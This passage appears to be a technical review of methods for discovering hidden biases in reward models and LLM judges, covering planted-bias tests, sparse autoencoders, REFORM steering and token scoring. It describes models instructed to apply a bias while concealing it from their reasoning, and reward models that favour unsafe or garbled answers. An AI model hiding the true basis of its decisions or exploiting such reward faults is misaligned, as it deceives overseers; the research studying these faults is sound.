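In a much more precise measurement, Arcuschin and colleagues found that their pipeline detected 85% of secretly planted biases. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to approve every loan application with a certain feature, reject every application with its opposite, and never mention the feature in its reasoning. They did this for 20 features in both directions, for a total of 40 cases. The pipeline found 34 of the biases and identified the direction correctly each time. In another 40 cases, they told the model to discuss the feature openly, and the pipeline correctly set all of them aside. Its accuracy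 across both sets was 92.5%.

The 85% measures how well the rest of the pipeline works once a feature is on the list. It reveals almost nothing about the proposer, because the researchers took the 20 features from their pipeline's earlier suggestions for the same task. The proposer had therefore already suggested every planted bias. All six misses happened later, when the model that checks the written reasoning wrongly marked the feature as cited by the loan officer.

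The planted biases were also extreme. The instructions told the model to *always* approve or reject, whereas the natural biases the pipeline reported changed the approval rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points. A test of the whole search would use features written by people who had not seen the proposer's suggestions and plant them at realistic strengths. This would be easy with a reward model, because Wang and colleagues' bonus works for any feature that a program can detect. Researchers could plant a preference for semicolons, Roman numerals or answers with an even number of paragraphs, then count how many the search found.

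### Repeating the search

Repeating a search gives some idea of what a single run misses. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds. They found a gender bias in all five runs, biases for English proficiency and formal tone in four, and a bias towards ethnic minorities in two. Each bias had the same direction in every run where it was found.

A bias that turns up in two runs out of five has roughly a 40% chance of appearing in any one run, so a developer who ran the search once would probably miss it. With three runs, the developer would still miss it about 22% of the time. The experiment doesn't separate runs in which the proposer failed to suggest the bias from runs in which the bias failed its test, and both failures are likely for effects this small.

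The overlap between runs might seem to offer a way of estimating how many biases remain. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones appear in a second catch. If two runs find n₁ and n₂ biases and have m in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two runs find 10 and 12 biases with six in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16 different biases, so about four remain to be found.

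The estimate is too low when some biases are harder to think of than others. Suppose a reward model has 100 biases, and each run finds each of the 50 obvious ones with probability 0.9 and each of the 50 obscure ones with probability 0.1. A typical run finds 50 biases, and two runs have about 41 in common, so the estimated total is 61. The two runs together find 59, so the researchers would conclude that two biases were left to find, when there were actually 41. Agreement between runs shows that the search is consistent, but the runs may all be missing the same biases.

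### Changing the teacher and the starting biases

BiasScope's two GPT-OSS teachers found 19 and 9 biases in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Lai and colleagues take this gap as a sign that more capable teachers find more biases, but it was much smaller with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, at 19 to 17.

Capability can't be the whole explanation, because the usual teacher, the older Qwen2.5-72B, found 29 and 27 biases. Its biases raised the judges' error rates less than GPT-OSS-120B's did. The Qwen judge's error rate rose to 48.1% with Qwen2.5-72B's biases and to 56.5% with GPT-OSS-120B's. A teacher may also find more biases because it writes more persuasively or is less strict about duplicates, without having thought of more features.

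The counts also don't show how much the lists overlap. For the LLaMA judge, the three teachers' lists could contain as few as 29 different biases, if the best teacher found everything the others did, or as many as 57, in which case even the best teacher missed about half of them. Comparing the lists' contents would measure coverage much better than comparing their lengths.

The names of the biases suggest that the results depend heavily on the teacher's vocabulary. In the experiment that started from social biases, the same five names appeared for all three judges: confirmation bias, length bias, complexity bias, action bias and moral licensing. The search for a fourth judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, started from the original library, which already included length bias, and its list contains the other four names. Some of this agreement may be real, since the judges could share biases and the first three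 searches used the same comparisons. But for two of the judges, "action bias" means a preference for detailed steps, even dangerous ones, while for LLaMA-3.1-8B it means a preference for answers that spare the user from having to act. The teacher seems to have applied an existing name to different mistakes.

Replacing the starting library also accidentally tested recall, because the search could now rediscover the seven biases that Lai and colleagues had removed. In one round, it named length bias, which was the example in the prompt, for all three judges and authority bias for one. It named none of the other five.

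The judges may not have had some of these biases, and one round is a short search. But several would have been nearly impossible to find. The program swaps the order of the answers at random, which hides a preference for position. A preference for text labelled as revised, or for the names of famous AI models, can't show up unless the responses contain such labels and names. With the original library, the teacher adds them deliberately. The starting biases therefore influence the teacher's ideas and also determine which features appear in the responses.

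### How alike are models' ideas?

Using several proposers helps most if they suggest different features. Yang and Shi's study gives some indication of how much the suggestions are likely to differ, although it concerns claims about machine learning rather than features of text.

A single model often repeats itself. In 24 runs of the selection procedure described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 240 hypotheses, but only 93 were distinct. Random choices from the 1,740 possible claims would have given about 225 distinct hypotheses. Some repetition is a sign of skill, because only 198 of the possible claims were true and a good proposer should return to those. But repetition also means that each new run adds fewer new ideas than the number of hypotheses it produces.

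Models from different companies also overlap in which claims they rate as likely. Claude Opus 5.5 made about 167 true claims, counting repeats, that a panel of two other Claude models had rated less than 50% likely on average. When Yang and Shi added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the panel, the average rating for 109 of these claims, about two-thirds, was no longer below 50%.

This agreement may reflect knowledge that both models had, since the claims were true and both benchmarks are public. It doesn't measure how often both models miss the same true claim, which is the more worrying kind of similarity. Still, a developer who adds a second strong proposer should expect many of its suggestions to match the first one's.

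Asking one model for more ideas at a time has limits as well. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied language model agents that run experiments to discover hidden scientific laws. On a chemistry benchmark, accuracy was 74.1% when the agent considered one or two hypotheses at each step and 79.0% when it considered four, with little further change up to 16. The percentages fit a test of 81 tasks, so the gain would be four tasks. The plateau may also come from the agent having to pick one hypothesis to pursue. A bias search tests all its candidates, so it could still benefit from longer lists.

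### When every step has the same blind spot

The proposer, the rewriter and the reference judge are all language models, and even models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text. If they share a blind spot, the later steps won't correct the proposer's omission.

A reward model might favour answers that end with an offer of further help. A proposer might not list this habit because it is so common in chatbot text. If a person added it to the list, the rewriter might replace the offer with a friendly closing remark, leaving much of the effect in place. The judge might then prefer the version with the offer, and the search would discard the feature as harmless. Each step could fail because language models treat the habit as normal.

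Wang and colleagues use rewriters from three companies, which protects against the tendencies of any one company's models, but not against tendencies they all share. Human help at one step doesn't fix the other steps. People can suggest features that the proposer missed, but the judge will still reject any that it rates as desirable. Having people rate a sample of the rejected features would show how often this happens.

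### Ways to widen the search

Hiding the purpose from the proposer takes no extra work, but it has not been shown to help. Wang and colleagues could test it by giving the proposer the same responses with and without the purpose stated, then counting the suggestions in each case that do not match any well-known bias.

More varied samples help when a feature is missing from the responses. Collecting more text is an inefficient way to find rare features, so it makes more sense to create unusual responses on purpose. A program could misspell words, change the spacing, reorder paragraphs or switch languages halfway through. The typo that led to triple spaces suggests that even crude changes to the text could lead to new candidate biases. Random changes also don't require a language model to think of them. BiasScope alters responses in a more directed way, but it adds only biases that are already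 in the library.

Using several proposers helps if they miss different biases. In the example with 100 biases, a single run finds 10% of the obscure ones, so five independent runs would find 41%. If all five proposers overlooked the same features, the figure would stay close to 10%. Running a few different models on the same responses and publishing how much their proposals overlap would show which case is closer to reality.

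Researchers can also ask for suggestions that other models would not make. Yang and Shi's selection procedure includes an instruction to keep drafts that the model believes but expects other models to doubt. The selected claims beat the panel's expectations by 2.87 true claims per run, compared with 1.32 for a random choice from the same drafts. The panel had doubted 67% of the claims the procedure kept and 54% of those it dropped. It is unclear whether this result would hold for other models, since the same rule improved GPT-6 Astra's claims on one benchmark but not on the other.

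Pursuing novelty reduces accuracy. Yang and Shi also tested instructions that they had optimised to score well with an AI judge of novelty and quality. These instructions banned some kinds of claim as too obvious, and the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68%. That would be a serious loss for a research assistant. In a bias search, a wrong suggestion adds one more test, so a proposer can be wrong much more often in exchange for a few unusual ideas.

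Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline also accepts candidates from people. The researchers took three features found in one task and tested them by hand in the others. English proficiency, found in the loan task, raised the acceptance rate in hiring by 21.5 percentage points, while the largest bias in their main results was 6 points. The model usually cited language skills openly, so the result did not meet their definition of a hidden bias, but a definition based only on effect size would have ranked it first.

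Human suggestions can also make a description more precise. After the pipeline found that fluency in Spanish helped job applicants, Arcuschin and colleagues tested French, German and Mandarin as well. In a first round of 200 résumés, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points across four models, while the effects of French and German were between −2.5 and 2 points. None of these results was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But they suggest that the models were responding to something about Spanish, perhaps an association with ethnicity, rather than to languages in general.

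Varying existing candidates can produce features that the samples lack. Of Wang and colleagues' 17 final candidates, five appeared in 0.0% of ordinary responses. If they checked about 250 responses for each, the true frequencies are probably below 1.2%. One of the five, triple spaces, came from repeated variation, and some of the other four may have too. But variation mostly produces similar ideas. A series of small changes can turn spelling mistakes into extra spaces, but probably not into a checklist for reporting someone to the police.

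A model may not explore new directions even when it is told which ones it has not tried. Yu and colleagues' system keeps a record of unexplained results and untried directions, and shows it to the agent. The record seems to have helped the agent more with reconsidering old ideas than with finding new ones. In 243 attempts at discovering physical laws, the share in which the agent explored too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%, or by about five attempts, while the share in which it kept an idea despite contrary evidence fell from 15.7% to 9.5%.

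Researchers can at least publish every candidate their search tested, whatever mix of methods it uses. Arcuschin and colleagues' results tables use "n.s." both for features that failed the test and for features that the proposer never suggested for that model. Separate marks would show readers which biases the search found evidence against and which it never tested. Other researchers could then start with the features missing from the list of candidates.

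## Searches that start from the reward model or its data

A program can search for candidate features without a language model suggesting them. It can look for patterns in preference data or in a reward model's internal activity, steer text towards answers that the reward model misjudges, or score every possible one-word answer. These searches can find features that a language model would never suggest. But their output may be a column of numbers, a garbled response or a ranked list of words, and someone still has to work out which general feature explains it.

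### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Language models represent text as long lists of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses such a list as a combination of separate features:

1. The encoder turns the list h into a new list z, which has one value for each feature.
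2. A sparsity rule makes most of these values zero, so that only a few features describe any one text.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by a fixed pattern of numbers for that feature and adds up the results. This gives ĥ, an approximation of the original list.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss, which *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives in its basic form as

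$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The training doesn't specify which features to find, so it doesn't build in any assumptions about what a bias should look like.

### What's In My Human Feedback?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for preferences in seven datasets of response comparisons. They worked with ordinary text embeddings, not a reward model's internal activity. For each pair of responses, they subtracted one embedding from the other, giving 1,536 numbers that represent how the responses differ. They trained a separate autoencoder on these differences for each dataset, with only 32 features, about four of them active for any one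 pair. For example, a pair might have a value of +2.1 for a feature that turns out to mean "uses lists" and −1.4 for one that means "asks a clarifying question" (both values are invented). These signs would mean that the first response uses lists more and the second asks more clarifying questions.

The features have no names at first, so GPT-5 reads five response pairs with large values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. For each description, GPT-5-mini then reads 300 other pairs and decides which response fits the description better, if either does. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these decisions and the feature's values, and the description with the highest fidelity becomes the feature's name.

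Finally, Movva and colleagues estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β shows whether people tend to choose responses with the feature after controlling for length. The table shows some of the results, with the change in predicted win rate in percentage points.

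| Collection | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by users of a chatbot comparison site) | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
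| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The refusal feature seriously affected safety, because many of the refusals were correct responses to harmful requests and users often voted for an unsafe answer instead. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes chose the safe response in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where random guessing would get 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons with the largest values for this feature and retrained the model, its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. This links a single named feature to a specific fault in a reward model, which He and colleagues could not do by retraining on a whole list of features.

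The sustainability result is correct but easy to misread as hostility to environmentalism. In fact, 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and when the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalise irrelevant advice, or to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. The regression can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measures a correlation in the data. Counterfactual pairs could distinguish them if they included prompts where sustainability is relevant, such as questions about cutting a household's emissions.

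### Do the proposer's expectations return?

Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads individual comparisons and suggests principles that might explain them. They took the top ten features from each method on each of five collections. Of the autoencoder's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the language model's 50. The language model missed the LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers and the annotators' dislike of sustainability advice. Its suggestions were broader, such as answering the question directly and with specifics.

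This is good evidence that searching the data can find features that a language model misses when it reads one comparison at a time. But when the researchers put both sets of features into one regression, 21 of the language model's features remained significant, along with 34 of the autoencoder's, and on one safety dataset the language model had more, eight to four. They also mention another prompting-based method that did find the safety problem in LMArena. The autoencoder and the language model therefore seem to work best together.

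The comparison also seems to use the autoencoder's own values for its features, while a language model judged whether responses fitted the suggested principles. If so, the 43 successes were achieved with the feature values, and the written descriptions might predict people's choices less well. Average fidelity was only 0.33 across all 32 features. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because GPT-5-mini can give only three answers and the feature's values are continuous. But with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, so an accepted description may capture only a small part of what the feature responds to.

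The naming step reintroduces a language model's expectations. Five pairs of responses usually differ in several ways, and GPT-5 may describe only the most familiar difference. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features received a description that passed the test, and the researchers excluded the rest from further analysis. Some of the excluded features are probably noise, but others may be real patterns that GPT-5 couldn't describe. In a search for unknown biases, a person should review the excluded features before discarding them.

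Two results give some evidence that the named features are meaningful. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response, and their reasons matched at least one of the four active features 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. Two training runs on HH-RLHF with different random seeds also produced very similar features, whereas the suggestions from Arcuschin and colleagues' proposer varied between runs.

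But the list of features isn't complete. The autoencoder for Community Alignment found 24 distinct features when its size was set to 32, and 72 when it was set to 128. Movva and colleagues chose the smaller size because the larger one produced more duplicates and didn't predict choices any better. A bias search might reasonably choose the larger size, since a rare feature can matter even if it barely improves the average prediction.

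The method is also limited by its embeddings, which mainly represent what a text means, so extra spaces between words may hardly change them. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. In predicting people's choices, the autoencoder's features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so a reward model trained on HH-RLHF must use much information that these features don't capture.

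### Looking inside the reward model

Searching a reward model's internal activity avoids this problem in principle, because anything that changes the score must first change the activity that produces it. If triple spaces raise the reward, the activity must contain some trace of them. Researchers had already trained probes, which are simple predictors, on the sparse features of language models shaped by human feedback (RLHF), as *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* describes. The probes estimated what feedback each model had absorbed, and the researchers compared the estimates with the real feedback.

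Later work studied reward models themselves. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with so many features that GPT-4o had to name them, using the texts that activated each one. One name was structured, analytical content about calculation and programming, and another was ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. *SparseRM* (2025) took its names from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features. Of the ten most prominent features on a test of truthfulness, four concerned whether a statement was correct, including one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". Most of these names describe things a reward model should respond to. They help explain its scores but are too broad to reveal an odd preference.

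Much of the work since then starts with a fault the researchers chose. *SteerRM* (2026) creates pairs of responses that differ in formatting, finds the internal features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* starts with paraphrases, added phrases and trigger words planted during training. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that existing methods for editing reward models correct a bias someone specified in advance. These methods could repair a bias after a search has found it, but the search is still needed.

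Wang and colleagues tried looking more directly for undesirable internal features that raise the reward. Their first experiments were less fruitful than their search with a proposer, though they still consider the approach viable. One likely difficulty is that most features that raise the reward do so for good reasons. Someone has to name the features before a judge can pick out the bad ones, and vague names like "ethical considerations" make that hard.

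### Steering text towards a mistake

REFORM, a method that Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, introduced, uses the reward model to create responses that it will misjudge. To find good responses with low scores, it starts with a language model π that has learned to write the kind of response people preferred. This model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, REFORM takes the most likely next tokens, V_k, and chooses the one that minimises

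$$r(x, [y_{<i}, v]) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where y_{<i} is the text so far, v is a possible next token, and α controls how strongly the method favours likely tokens. Suppose a refusal begins "That would be", and the choice is between "dangerous", with a probability of 0.60 and a reward of 2.0, and "DANGEROUS", with a probability of 0.05 and a reward of 0.5. These numbers are invented. If α is 0.5, the totals are 2.26 and 2.00, so REFORM writes the word in capitals. If α is 1, they are 2.51 and 3.50, and it writes the word normally. To find bad responses with high scores, the method uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and maximises the reward instead.

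The procedure needs no list of suspected features, and it can expose faults specific to one reward model. In a later version, Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* reports that the procedure exploited a weakness with multilingual text in reward models based on Qwen but not in those based on Mistral 7B.

But each result is a single response rather than a feature that explains the score. One user in the test data asked how to crash the financial markets with a cyberattack. An answer with practical suggestions scored 2.1, while REFORM's refusal scored −1.2. The researchers label this failure "capitalization of harmful words", and the refusal does have capital letters in strange places. But it also has misspellings, broken grammar and some advice about hiring a cybersecurity firm, any of which could also have lowered the score.

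The example also differs from a bias as Wang and colleagues define it. People dislike garbled text too, so a penalty for it is reasonable, but this penalty is so large that it outweighs the difference between refusing and helping. REFORM's advantage was in finding good responses with low scores. Bad responses with high scores are closer to what a bias search needs, and REFORM had no clear advantage in finding those over random changes or a language model working from a prepared list of attributes.

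A high score for a bad response can be hard to interpret. When a user asked how to steal personal data, REFORM produced a misspelled answer that scored 6.0, compared with 3.4 for the answer annotators preferred. Both answers explain how to do it, so it isn't obvious that ranking the misspelled one higher is an important mistake.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes another search of this kind, which edits existing responses. It measures how sensitive the reward is to each word, has GPT-4o rephrase the most sensitive words without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the reward model's preference between two responses flips. In one example, a supportive reply to someone who drinks to feel better originally said "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and the edited version opens with "Wow". The edited reply ranked lower, possibly because of its breezier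 tone, but the search had also reworded the other response, so this pair alone can't show whether the tone was the cause.

Pathmanathan and Huang used the failures directly as training data, so they didn't need general descriptions of them. They created failures for only 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model on the enlarged set. On average, the retrained model was more robust to added length, capitals, repetition and misspellings, and its accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell by less than two percentage points. They say they prioritized finding failures at scale over interpretability. Their method may be enough for a developer who only wants a more robust reward model, but it won't show whether the failures share a cause or whether the retraining removed it.

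Wang and colleagues point out that such examples don't easily translate into descriptions of general biases. Describing a general bias would take many failures and text to compare them with, which the same language model could write by choosing at random among the same likely tokens. Features that are more common in the steered text than in the random text would be reasonable candidates for biases. Looking only for what the failures have in common would be misleading, because choosing unlikely tokens tends to garble text whatever the reward model prefers.

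### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Instead of sampling answers, they had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. Models based on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers and those based on Gemma scored 256,000, including word fragments, code, emoji and different kinds of blank space.

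Two reward models from the same developer ranked the answers very differently. One put variations of "love" and "wonder" at the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. The other put "freedom" first and gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, below almost every fragment of computer code. The researchers suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected examples used for training. A complete search can find answers like "sonder", which few proposers would suggest.

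The search is complete only for one prompt and answers of one token. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 16 billion possible answers of two tokens and 2 quadrillion of three. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method that changes tokens to improve the score, but it doesn't guarantee a complete search. Movva and colleagues question how far the one-token results apply to the prompts people normally write. For example, scoring a blank token as a whole answer doesn't show how triple spaces between words affect the score of a longer answer.

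The output is a ranking of words, so describing a general preference requires another step. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with published lists of word frequency. When the question asked for the "best" thing ever, more common words scored higher in all ten models. Positive words also tend to be common, so the researchers accounted for this. The effect of frequency was then significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst", so the apparent preference for common words depends heavily on the question.

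*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) goes further by combining the token scores with tools from psycholinguistics. The researchers found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, and traced them to the original language models. The differences persisted when they trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of data. This method produced a general finding, stated in words, without a proposer. However, the researchers chose the vocabulary for describing values, so a preference that fits none of its categories could go unnoticed.

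### Combining the searches

A machine search could supply the examples, a language model could describe them, and counterfactual pairs could test the descriptions. For a single topic, the procedure might be:

1. Collect ordinary responses to several thousand prompts. Add copies with random changes to spelling, spacing and order, and responses that REFORM has steered towards a high reward. Include randomly steered text for comparison, and score everything with the reward model.
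2. Train sparse autoencoders on the differences between responses to the same prompt, using both text embeddings and the reward model's internal activity. Keep the features that predict a higher reward after accounting for length.
3. Show several language models some pairs in which a feature is strong and some in which it is absent. Check their descriptions on new pairs, and give a person any feature that none of them can describe.
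4. Test each description on counterfactual pairs from held-out prompts, using several rewriters and the reference judge.
5. Run the edited pairs through the autoencoders. If the intended feature hasn't become stronger, the description or the edit is wrong. If other features have changed as well, they may explain the reward.

The separate studies cover much of this, but with gaps between them:

| Step | What researchers have tried | What those studies leave open |
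|---|---|---|
| Steer responses towards mistakes | Pathmanathan and Huang, for retraining | Comparing steered text with randomly steered text to find general features |
| Find patterns with an autoencoder | Movva and colleagues, on people's choices | Predicting a reward model's scores instead |
| Describe the patterns | Movva and colleagues, with one language model | Following up the features that it couldn't describe |
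| Test with counterfactual pairs | Wang and colleagues, on a proposer's suggestions | Testing descriptions that came from an autoencoder |
| Check the edits with the autoencoder | None of these three studies | Whether it detects changes that a language model grader misses |

Using a reward model's scores in the second step should make that step easier, since they are cheaper and more consistent than people's choices.

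The procedure could still miss a feature such as triple spaces. Random changes to the spacing would put the feature into the sample, and the reward model's internal activity should contain some trace of it. But the language models might read two responses with identical wording and report no difference. Under Movva and colleagues' rules, the feature would then drop out for lack of a good description. A person looking at the same pairs would probably notice the spaces at once.

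Whether the combined procedure is worth the extra work depends on how many more biases it finds than an ordinary proposer. Researchers could measure this by running both on the same budget against a reward model with planted biases.
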